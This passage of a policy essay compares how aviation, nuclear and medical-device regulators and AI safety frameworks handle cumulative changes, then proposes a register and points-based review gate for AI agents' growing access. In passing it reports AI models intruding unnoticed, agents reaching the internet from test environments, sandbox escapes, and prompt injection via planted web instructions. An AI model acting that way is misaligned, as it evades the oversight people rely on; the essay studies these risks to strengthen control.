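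Giving MCAS greater authority and relying on one sensor were much more dangerous together than either was alone. A faulty sensor matters little if the software can barely move the aircraft, and powerful software is less dangerous if a second sensor can reveal a false reading. The argument that MCAS was minor also no longer held, because it was based on an earlier version of the system.

US rules on changed aircraft take account of the combined effect of successive changes, at least on paper. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a change is significant, it has to consider it together with previous relevant design changes. An aircraft with a significant change generally has to meet current safety standards in the areas the change affects, while other areas can meet older ones.

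An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how this had worked for the MAX. It reported in October 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Different groups had received information about the system in fragments, which made it hard for any of them to recognize what the system could do. The panel recommended revising the rules so that regulators would evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

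The FAA also depended heavily on Boeing for information. Boeing employees acting as the agency's representatives did much of the safety analysis, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. A rule requiring someone to consider earlier changes does little good if that person receives only part of the design or lacks the authority to object.

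Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The law also gave the agency more control over company employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and directed it to improve how it certifies changed aircraft, including how it accounts for effects on the aircraft as a whole.

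### How much is a minimal increase?

Since 1962, operators of US nuclear plants have been able to make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. Every operator has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and evaluates how it would withstand various accidents. Under the rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, a change needs approval if it departs far enough from that report.

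Until 1999, an operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", according to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). Read literally, this required approval for any increase. The present rule, in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires approval for "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of accidents or equipment failures. It does not define "minimal" with a number.

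The operator makes this judgment itself. It must record its reasons, keep the records, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years. Each new change is compared with a safety report that is treated as including the effects of earlier changes, even if the operator hasn't updated the document yet. The baseline therefore moves with every change, as it did under the policy that let an agent's unattended time grow by 10% at each step.

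While preparing the 1999 version, NRC staff proposed treating an increase in an accident's consequences as "minimal" if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit. Suppose an accident would expose people to a radiation dose of 5 units, and the limit is 25. The first change could add 2 units, leaving a gap of 18, so the second could add 1.8. After ten such changes the dose would be about 18 units, and after 22 changes 90% of the original gap would be gone. A separate guideline value could stop the increases sooner.

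The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote in *Proposed Final Rule* (1999) that the choice of 10% was not sufficiently justified. The committee asked how the agency would keep frequent small changes from eroding safety margins. Some members thought the guideline value gave enough protection, and some thought the concern about 10% was exaggerated.

One member, Graham Wallis, objected more strongly. He pointed out that repeated percentage cuts eventually reduce a margin to practically nothing, and suggested that the NRC might as well admit that the rule let plants approach their limits "at a manageable rate". He accepted that this might be the right policy. But engineers had created the margins because their predictions were uncertain, and he knew of no argument that the uncertainty had shrunk.

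Wallis also noted a proposal from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, to allow changes that raised the estimated frequency of an accident by up to 10%. Because the percentage applies to the current frequency, each increase would make the next permitted increase larger, unless another rule prevented it. The staff's measure at least allows smaller increases as a plant nears its limit.

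Four of the rule's eight conditions don't depend on the size of an increase, and these are a more useful model for AI. An operator needs approval for any change that could cause a type of accident the safety report has not evaluated, or make important equipment fail with a new kind of result. Small steps don't weaken this test, because an accident that nobody has evaluated stays unevaluated however many changes the operator makes. The same test could have stopped the housing institute at step 3, but only if someone had noticed that access to the shared folder completed the lethal trifecta.

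An operator also needs approval to change the method it uses to calculate risk, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. Otherwise it could make a plant look safer by changing only the calculation. Anthropic replaced its original browser test with a harder one in 2026. Under this rule, that change would probably have counted as conservative, while a switch to an easier test would have needed approval.

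Another condition protects the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the containment building around a reactor. The committee noticed that an operator could weaken a barrier without changing its design limit, for example by adding a vent that can open below the pressure at which the building would fail. It recommended wording to cover such cases, but the current rule omits it.

Operators also wanted to know when they could assess several changes together, and some asked the NRC to allow it whenever the changes belonged to a single project. Assessing changes together can reveal dangerous combinations, but it can also let an improvement in one place offset a deterioration in another. Offsetting is fair if the changes depend on each other, but much less fair if the operator could later drop the improvement and keep the harmful change.

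### What each system compares

The trigger, meaning the condition that makes outside review compulsory, differs more between these systems than the basic method of comparison does.

| What is changing | Baseline | Trigger for outside review | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medical device (510(k)) | A similar device already on the market | Plans to sell the device | FDA |
| Cleared medical device | The version in the latest clearance | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Manufacturer |
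| AI device with an approved plan | The original and the latest modified version | A significant change outside the plan | Manufacturer |
| Aircraft | The certified design and relevant earlier changes | A change to the approved design, with stricter standards if it is significant | FAA, relying partly on company staff |
| Nuclear plant | The safety report, including changes already made | More than a minimal increase, a new type of accident, or another listed condition | Operator |

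The evidence of failure is much clearer than the evidence of success. The ASR XL shows that a long series of comparisons can lead back to devices that performed badly, and MCAS shows that a requirement to consider earlier changes can fail when nobody reviews all the changes together. Change control plans are too new to have much of a track record.

It is hard to judge from outcomes how well the nuclear rule controls small changes. An earlier version of the rule was already in force during the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979, and no US power reactor has melted down since, but neither fact is good evidence. Wallis complained in 1999 that the NRC's staff and the industry had little to say about what the revised rule would lead to.

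### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Software changes much faster than hip implants, aircraft or reactors. A nuclear operator may wait up to two years to summarize its changes for the NRC, whereas Claude Code's auto mode went from an optional preview to the default in about five months. Surgeons used the same hip implant long enough for a registry to measure its failure rate after five years. An AI assistant may get several new models and dozens of new features in that time, so a five-year failure rate would describe a product that no longer exists.

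AI also has little accident history. Joint replacement registries record each operation and can be used to compare one implant with all the others, but nobody keeps a similar register of AI agents and the harm they cause. Some of that harm is also hard to detect. A patient with a failed hip usually goes back to a doctor, but an intrusion by one of Anthropic's models went unnoticed for about seven months. Without such records, regulators have little basis for deciding how small an increase in risk must be to count as minimal, and they have no agreed limit from which to measure a margin.

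The 50.59 criteria may not readily apply to nuclear plants whose licenses rely more heavily on probability calculations, so the NRC has issued a separate guide for them, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. An AI company that copied the 50.59 rule would first need a safety report detailed enough to compare a change with.

The largest difference is that replacing the model in an AI agent can change how the agent uses every tool it has, whereas an engineer who replaces a pump can usually assume that the rest of the plant will behave as before. The FDA's plans come closest to dealing with this because they cover retrained models, but they work best when the task stays the same and the company can test the model on a suitable set of patients. A general assistant has no comparably narrow task and, unlike a hip implant, may face people who deliberately search for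 its weaknesses.

In some ways AI is easier to control. Implants are hard to recall, as Ardaugh and colleagues observed, but a developer can withdraw an AI tool quickly. This supports lighter review of changes whose effects are reversible. A developer that has kept an earlier version of an assistant can also run it beside the new one on the same tasks at little cost, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't test fifty years of designs against one another every time it changes the software.

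## What AI safety frameworks and laws count as a change worth reviewing

Nuclear operators and makers of heart monitors can look up which changes need approval. AI developers now have broadly similar rules in a European code of practice, laws in California and New York, and the companies' own safety frameworks. The drafters mostly had new and more capable models in mind. But a system can also gain access gradually while its model stays the same, and the rules differ in whether they would count that as a change worth reviewing.

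Suppose a developer fully reviews one of its most capable models before release, then offers an assistant that runs on it. In March the developer lets the assistant send email, in May it adds payments, and in July it lets the assistant work overnight without anyone approving its actions. The model itself never changes. Whether anyone has to review these steps depends on what triggers a review, what the developer compares the new arrangement with, and who decides. The incidents of July 2026 also make it important to know whether the rules cover models used only internally.

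### The European code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that the most capable models cause harm that spreads widely through the European market.

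Signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose. These may depend on time, the computing power used to train the model, the stage of development, who has access, the computing power the model uses to answer, or its affordances. Because these are only examples, a developer could choose trigger points that ignore affordances, though it would have to describe and justify its choice.

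A developer must do a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risk. Measure 7.6 lists examples of such grounds, including a material change in a model's affordances, such as through "access to additional tools". An appendix treats the level of human oversight as an affordance too, so letting a model run overnight could count even though it adds no tool. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

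Much therefore depends on which changes count as material. Suppose the developer decides in March that adding email is too small a change to be material, and decides the same about payments in May. The code should still cover the combined change, because the baseline is the reasoning in the developer's last report, not the assistant as it was two months earlier. If that reasoning relied on a person approving every action, the July change clearly undermines it.

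Signatories must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons would no longer hold, and the occurrence of any of them is a ground for reassessment. Anthropic's argument for releasing computer use early, for example, assumed that models needed only Level 2 safeguards. Under such a rule, the first Level 3 model would have been a ground for reassessing the release.

Even if no change meets the test of materiality, developers must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. This exemption does not include the word "materially", so on a literal reading one small new tool is enough to lose it. Developers can still skip the update if they will release a more capable model within a month,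 or if the current model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

The rule on reference models resembles the comparison of a new medical device with an earlier one (its predicate), but guards better against long chains of comparisons. A reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have completed the full assessment, so a model that used the comparison to skip parts of the assessment apparently cannot serve as a reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the skipped work. The exception for older models is less reassuring, since some never went through such an assessment.

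The code could also help fill a gap in the evidence on capability creep, because signatories must record key decisions in their risk assessments and describe how each model fits into larger systems. The AI Office can ask for these records. Each updated report also needs a changelog explaining how and why the developer changed it. With such records, an investigator could much more easily establish whether anyone had judged a series of steps as a whole.

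The code is less demanding about what a review must conclude. Developers must normally define their levels of risk in terms of capabilities, although they may add other measures. The risks that every signatory must consider are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Theft of one institute's interviews with tenants falls outside this list, so a developer could honestly reassess its assistant after every step and conclude that the systemic risk was still acceptable.

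The safety chapter also applies to model developers, not to deployers. If the housing institute itself added email, payments and overnight running, the chapter would not require it to review anything. The model's developer would have to reassess only if it had reasonable grounds to think that changes in how customers used the model had undermined its reasons for accepting the risk.

The code covers internal use, since signatories assess risks during development and the code defines "use" to include use by the developer. But its firmest deadlines depend on putting a model or a change on the market. OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face, was never meant for release, so it might never have reached one of those deadlines.

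### OpenAI's version of the European rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the European code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). Its examples of grounds for a new assessment are a material change in capabilities through further training, an integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. These examples omit the code's references to affordances and additional tools, which matters for added access.

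OpenAI's six-month rule is also looser than the code's. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Adding email would be enough to rule out that exemption under the code, but under OpenAI's version the developer in the test case could add email, payments and overnight running and still skip the update, since the model is the same.

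These differences may have little legal effect, because OpenAI calls the document a public summary and signatories have agreed to the code itself. But employees are more likely to consult their own company's framework than the code. An instruction to reassess integrations that materially increase risk is hard to apply, because employees would have to do much of the assessment to find out whether it was necessary.

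### How Anthropic replaced its compute trigger

Anthropic no longer uses the numerical trigger in its October 2024 policy, which called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), using three times the computing power three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase.

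If Anthropic measured from the last assessment, a series of small increases would still set off this trigger. Three successive increases of 50% would bring a model to about 3.4 times the assessed level, and a fourth would bring it to about 5.1 times and trigger a new assessment.

The six-month interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy's update page that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, that the delay improved their quality, and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work. This was not creep, because Anthropic disclosed the lapse and gave a sensible reason, though doubling a limit after missing it by three days invites suspicion. The bigger problem is that six months is now a long time in AI development. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to the far more capable GPT-6 Astra in about two months.

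The compute trigger would not have caught any step in the test case, because adding an email tool requires no training. The six-month trigger might have caught it, but only if Anthropic counted new tools as improvements made after training.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July, has no compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. None of the three steps in the test case would require a separate analysis, but the next Risk Report would cover the assistant's model even if the model had not changed.

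Anthropic must estimate the total risk that remains after its safeguards, not just the increase since the last report, which helps address concerns about cumulative change. It must also discuss important changes in its safeguards and how they affect the overall risk. For example, if it had relied on a person to approve every payment, removing that person would belong in the report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

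The policy also covers some internal models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These rules might not have caught the open connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which was a fault in a test environment rather than a decision to use a more dangerous model.

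One threshold in the policy depends partly on access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. To qualify, a system needs only a moderate ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. A company could therefore bring an unchanged model over the threshold by giving it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training and testing of its successors, and later perhaps in governments. An assistant that pays a small institute's invoices would be far below it.

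The new arrangement also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check whether one model is "significantly" more capable than another as they could check a fourfold increase, at least if Anthropic published its estimates. Publication can also come late. A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before it appears, and the next report may come six months afterwards. A tool added just after that date could therefore wait almost seven months for its first published review.

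Anthropic also gave up a promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The current version separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits to following the recommendations only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic's rule about stopping if the total is too high is now weaker, even though its schedule for reviewing the total has improved.

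### When OpenAI's own framework applies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a separate policy for the most serious dangers, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards reports do not address. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Two of OpenAI's examples are relevant to creep. The framework covers any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the change means the earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies.

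Whether adding payments would require a new review therefore depends partly on which arguments the earlier report relied on. OpenAI describes several possible arguments that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including that the model lacks the necessary access or that it reliably follows instructions. Adding payments could invalidate the first argument without affecting the second. Running the model overnight would remove human oversight, so it would matter most if the report had relied on people watching.

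This is a sensible baseline because it is the argument that justified the earlier deployment. A team that rereads the report would see which assumptions had changed, which it might miss if it remembered only that its model passed. In doubtful cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. The group also recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

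The framework defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which excludes most of what could go wrong in the test case. An assistant that emptied one company's bank account would cause far less damage than that. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other safety work, such as the monitors and confirmation prompts it described for Operator.

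In August 2026 OpenAI used the framework to reduce access. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI restricted the network and tool access of its more capable models, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

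A test result thus led directly to tighter limits on access. This is the framework's main strength, and it works even for a model that no customer has used. But while OpenAI has to reconsider a model's tools when it finds that the model is more dangerous, it has to reconsider the model after adding a tool only if someone judges that the change is significant and could reach a threshold.

The definition of the Critical level already assumes access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could find and exploit such flaws "with the right tools and access". A model therefore has the same rating whether it is isolated or connected to the open internet. This helps OpenAI plan for what the model could do if someone made a mistake, but the rating will not show how much the danger changes when someone connects the model to the internet.

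The framework was out of date by then. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update it again before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk.

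None of the 2025 framework's examples describes a change to a test environment, such as the shared package service that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research as a separate stage, with sandboxes as the main protection, before internal and then external deployment. These stages fit the summer's events better because the agents gained dangerous access before any deployment.

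### Google, California and New York

Google DeepMind started with thresholds similar to Anthropic's. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Under the September 2025 version, Google reassesses a released model if it gains "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better. A product manager might well call sending email a new capability, but if the word refers only to what the model itself can do, none of the three steps requires a reassessment. The 2025 version also extended Google's safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses, mainly because of the danger from models that can do AI research.

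California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define a substantial modification and leaves the largest developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as one.

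OpenAI's document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does not define a substantial modification. Its main rule on updating reports applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. A developer could reasonably argue that adding an email tool modifies the assistant and not the model, and so publish nothing new under the Californian law at any of the three steps.

To meet these legal requirements, OpenAI covers a broader set of risks than its own policy does. They include events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in losses, and autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. If an attacker hijacked the payment tool of an assistant with a million users and took slightly more than $1,000 from each in one attack, the losses would pass $1 billion. If a person approved every payment, such a theft would be less likely and harder to call autonomous.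 By this definition, the assistant becomes a serious concern only when it can both make payments and run unattended, but the law does not clearly require a review at that point.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI says only that its processes apply to internal models "in some cases". Legislators revised New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow SB 53 closely, so the test case would probably have much the same result there.

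GovAI describes the companies' frameworks, which were written for ever larger models, as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. This helps explain the similarities.

### How the three steps would fare

| Text | Baseline | What email, payments and unattended running would require | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The reasons for accepting the risk in the last report | A full review before any step that materially undermines those reasons; otherwise usually at the next six-month update | Covered, but the firmest deadlines apply to the market |
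| Anthropic's policy | Total risk in scheduled reports; models already analyzed for extra ones | No review at any particular step; the next Risk Report covers the model | Covered if the risks are high enough |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Earlier reports on capabilities and safeguards | A review at a step that makes those reports inapplicable and could reach a threshold | Significant agents covered |
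| Google DeepMind's framework | The model as last assessed | A review only if a step counts as a meaningful new capability | Some large-scale uses covered |
| California's SB 53 | The model as last released | A new report only if the developer considers the model substantially modified | Covered for catastrophic risk |

Of these texts, only the European code explicitly names additional tools as a possible reason to reassess an existing model. Even under the code, the email step alone would probably not require an immediate review. Unattended running is the most likely of the three steps to require one, because loss of control is one of the risks that signatories must consider and the code treats human oversight as an affordance. Payments are harder to classify because they could greatly increase the damage from a hijacked assistant without affecting any argument about weapons or loss of control.

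In every case the developer first decides whether a change matters. The EU's AI Office receives full reports and can ask for more evidence, but it may not hear about a change that the developer considers immaterial until the next update. The code's model arrangement is meant to make the internal decision more independent. A company that follows it puts at least one senior executive with no responsibility for research or products in charge of monitoring these risks. That person would be better placed to object than the housing institute's team, which judged its own requests.

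### Testing a model with tools it does not have yet

There is a good argument for triggers based on capability. If a developer tests its model with the best available tools before release, the review already covers tools the developer may add later. OpenAI aims to test with the best available scaffolds (the software and tools around a model). Signatories of the European code must test with tools that match those they plan or are considering for the model. The developer in the test case could have tested its assistant with email, payments and no human oversight before March. Reviewing each step separately might then have added little.

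This is better than repeatedly comparing the assistant with last month's version, and it can save work. But developers cannot test with tools that don't exist yet. The harness that sharply raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score came after the model's release. OpenAI acknowledges the problem by treating any single capability measurement as a lower bound.

Such tests also mainly measure whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. A developer could correctly conclude that its model can't build a biological weapon with any available tool and still know little about what happens when the assistant reads a malicious message at night. To cover the three steps in advance, the developer would also have to test for that.

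### Who checks Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a regular judgment of total risk. In each one, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also review its decisions to start using certain models internally between reports, describe how it made them, and discuss whether they still appear reasonable in light of new information. Reviewing old approvals this way gives a company a chance to notice when one is no longer justified.

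Anthropic accepts in its policy that developers will not always be able to argue that the risk from misalignment is low because a model's capabilities are limited. It recommends that they be allowed to rely heavily on this argument while the risk is only plausible, and expects them to add other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. That could include monitoring, restrictions on internal access, and evidence that models lack a tendency to deceive or sabotage. The policy sets no measurable point at which limited capability stops being enough, so Anthropic has to judge when that happens.

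Readers of the public version may be unable to check that judgment, because Anthropic can redact it to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. The company must disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees receive the full report. An outside reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, would see nearly all of the report and comment publicly on the reasoning and the redactions.

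Anthropic is working towards regular outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. By then, the argument that the models are not capable enough to be dangerous would probably no longer hold.

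## How a review of cumulative change would work

Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a calendar, so the company can add several tools between reports. A review gate stops work until someone with authority has judged the risk. A gate for cumulative change would stop work once a system's access had grown by a set amount since the last full review. Researchers and regulators have already proposed or used most of the parts it would need.

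### A register that software can enforce

The review starts with a register, a dated list of everything the system can access or do, with an owner and a reason for each entry. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which discusses AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, includes a register in its minimum set of controls. It also asks for a business owner, a technical owner, a statement of purpose, and a process for managing changes to prompts, models, tools and data sources. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which discusses agents that make payments, adds that a firm should know how to revoke an agent's authority. It distinguishes what an agent can technically do from what it is allowed to do, and a register should record both.

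A list that people update by hand soon falls out of date. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes having software enforce it. The software computes a short fingerprint of the agent's complete tool list and stores it in a digital certificate. Whenever the agent asks to use a password or account, the software recomputes the fingerprint. If the agent has gained a tool, the fingerprints don't match, and it loses access until a person or organization reauthorizes it. Zhou gives the example of a coding agent, certified to write and test code, that picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under existing systems, its credentials would remain valid.

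For closed-source tools, the fingerprint covers only the public description, so a vendor could change how a tool behaves without triggering a review. A larger weakness is that Zhou's scheme requires someone to look at every change but doesn't specify what to compare it with. If reviewers compare each new tool list with the previous one, they will reason just as the housing institute's team did.

### What to compare, and when

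In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues also recommend auditing every proposal to change a system's affordances, including its plugins, its guardrails and the number of people it reaches. The audits become more thorough as the system's abilities and total access grow. Adding web forms to an assistant that already has email and private files would therefore be audited more closely than adding them to a text-only one. This approach accounts for total access, but it requires many increasingly expensive audits. Sharkey and colleagues say they put safety ahead of cost.

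Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. If a new tool invalidates the certificate, the developer must apply again with new evidence. Renewal can be faster if the update is minor and the body approved an earlier version. This is reasonable for one change, but over twenty changes, each renewal could shift the baseline for the next. The body could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that went through the full procedure.

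When manufacturers modify a medical device, the FDA already asks them to compare it with the last version the agency reviewed. Reviewers of AI access could likewise compare a system with the version that last had a full review, and keep a running total of changes since then. Each extension of access would add points, and once the total passed a limit, the next extension would have to wait for a new full review. The points need not measure risk accurately, because their purpose is to prompt a review of the whole system before too many changes accumulate.

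### Testing the tools together

A full review has to test a system's capabilities in combination. Shavit and colleagues describe an early developer who built an agent to fix problems with cloud services and tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. They warn that such tests don't show whether the agent can reliably chain these steps together. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 20 steps without error only about 82% of the time. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

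The reviewer also has to consider tools that are not in the register. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's contextual capabilities, which it can use with its present affordances, from its reachable capabilities, which include what it could do with affordances it can obtain by using the present ones. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator. Similarly, an assistant with no email tool may find a website that sends messages for free.

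Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical, since 40 tools form 9,880 groups of three. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) recommends analyzing agents by the kinds of action they can take, such as running code or modifying documents, because many tools do similar things. If the 40 tools allow six kinds of action, the reviewer considers only 20 groups of three. This loses some detail, since two email tools may differ in what they let through, but it makes the review feasible.

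### Reasons that expire, and someone who can act on them

Each approval in the register should include its premise and the condition under which that premise lapses. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended such arguments for the most capable models, but left open when and how developers should update them after deployment, as a question for later research. Recording the lapse condition at approval partly answers that question. A person should be able to check the condition, so "the model fails our sandbox escape test" is usable, but "the model is still weak" is too vague.

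Nobody will think of every premise, so approvals also need an expiry date. Shavit and colleagues suggested in 2023 that agents could periodically "time out" until a person reviewed and reauthorized them. They wanted to keep agents from accidentally running too long, but the same method works for permissions. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes permissions that are valid only during set periods, and software that refuses an action when it is unclear whether a permission covers it.

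Finally, somebody must be able to take access away. Sharkey and colleagues call for clear ways to recall a system or restrict its affordances. They see little purpose in testing for danger unless a bad result triggers an enforceable plan. They suggest writing some of these plans into code, so that training stops automatically. The person who decides whether to withdraw access should not belong to the team whose work would be stopped.

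### The housing institute with a gate

Suppose the security officer at the housing institute had used such a gate from the start. Fetching public material or running code in a sandbox scores 1 point. Opening private files, or sending email or forms with a person's approval, scores 2. Removing the requirement for a person's approval scores 3. The officer must carry out a full review before the points added since the last review exceed 5, or before a new tool completes a combination known to be dangerous. If an assumption behind an earlier access decision no longer holds, she must at least reconsider that decision.

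The register might then look like this. The reasons are those the team gave in its original requests.

| Month | Affordance | Owner | Premise | Lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reading and writing text | Security officer | A person reads everything before it leaves the institute | Anything leaves unread |
| 1 | Web search | Librarian | Queries go to one search company | The assistant contacts any other site |
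| 3 | Following links to full pages | Librarian | Sessions that use the web contain no private material | The assistant can open private files |
| 6 | Shared folder | Data manager | A session that opens the folder loses web access | One session can use both |
| 8 | Code in a sandbox | IT technician | The sandbox has no network connection, and the model fails an escape test | Either stops being true |
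| 11 | Email with a prompt | Office manager | A person reads each message before approving it | Prompts end, or staff approve a planted bad message |
| 14 | Web forms with a prompt | Data manager | A person reads each form before approving it | Prompts end, or staff approve a planted bad form |
| 18 | Running overnight without prompts | Head of research | Email and forms wait until morning | Either goes out overnight |

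The gate applies to the first request, because unread search queries contradict an assumption behind the original approval. The officer spends an hour reviewing the request and allows unread queries to one search company. Two months later, the team wants the assistant to open full pages, which means contacting sites that anyone might run. The officer agrees, provided that nobody pastes private material into a session that uses the web.

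Granting the month 6 request for the shared folder would make that premise false and complete the lethal trifecta, so the officer begins a full review. She puts an invented interview in a test folder and hidden instructions on a test website, asks the assistant a hundred questions about rents, and checks whether the interview turns up in the website's logs. If it does, she has a reason to refuse the request. Even if it doesn't, a more cleverly written page might succeed, so she lets staff use either the folder or the web in a session, but never both.

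The running total now starts again from zero. Sandboxed code, email and web forms bring it to 5, which is within the limit. Running overnight would bring it to 8, and no one would be awake to read and approve the emails and forms. After a second full review, the officer lets the assistant read and calculate overnight but has it hold emails and forms until morning.

| Request | Points | Rule that stops only single requests above 3 | Total since the text-only version | Total since the last full review |
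|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1 | Passes | 1 | 1 |
| Full pages | 1 | Passes | 2 | 2 |
| Shared folder | 2 | Passes | 4 | 4, full review because of the combination |
| Code in a sandbox | 1 | Passes | 5 | 1 |
| Email | 2 | Passes | 7 | 3 |
| Web forms | 2 | Passes | 9 | 5 |
| Overnight running | 3 | Passes | 12 | 8, full review |

A rule that applies only to single requests lets all seven through. If the officer had relied on the running total alone, she would first have stopped work at the email request in month 11, when the interviews had already been exposed for five months. The total is a poor way to catch dangers that people already know how to describe, but it is useful for dangers nobody has listed, because it forces a review even when no specific alarm has gone off.

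Resetting the total after each full review is risky because a slow drift could pass a long series of reviews. The officer should therefore also see the total since the first version, which has reached 12 by month 18. Following Quinn's advice to the self-torturer, she should set the limit of 5 before she knows which request it will stop.

### A false alarm

Suppose that after the review in month 6 the team asks for six connections to public statistics, one after another, and nothing else. Each can only read published tables and scores 1 point. The sixth brings the total to 6, so the officer must carry out a full review. It takes her two weeks and she finds nothing wrong, so the team is justifiably annoyed.

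The officer could prevent a repetition by raising the limit to 10 or by scoring public sources at half a point. She can test both changes on the old register. With a limit of 10, the running total would not have stopped any of the original seven requests before overnight running. With half points, the six statistics connections add up to only 3, while the original requests still take the total past 5 at email. The second change therefore removes the false alarm with little loss of protection.

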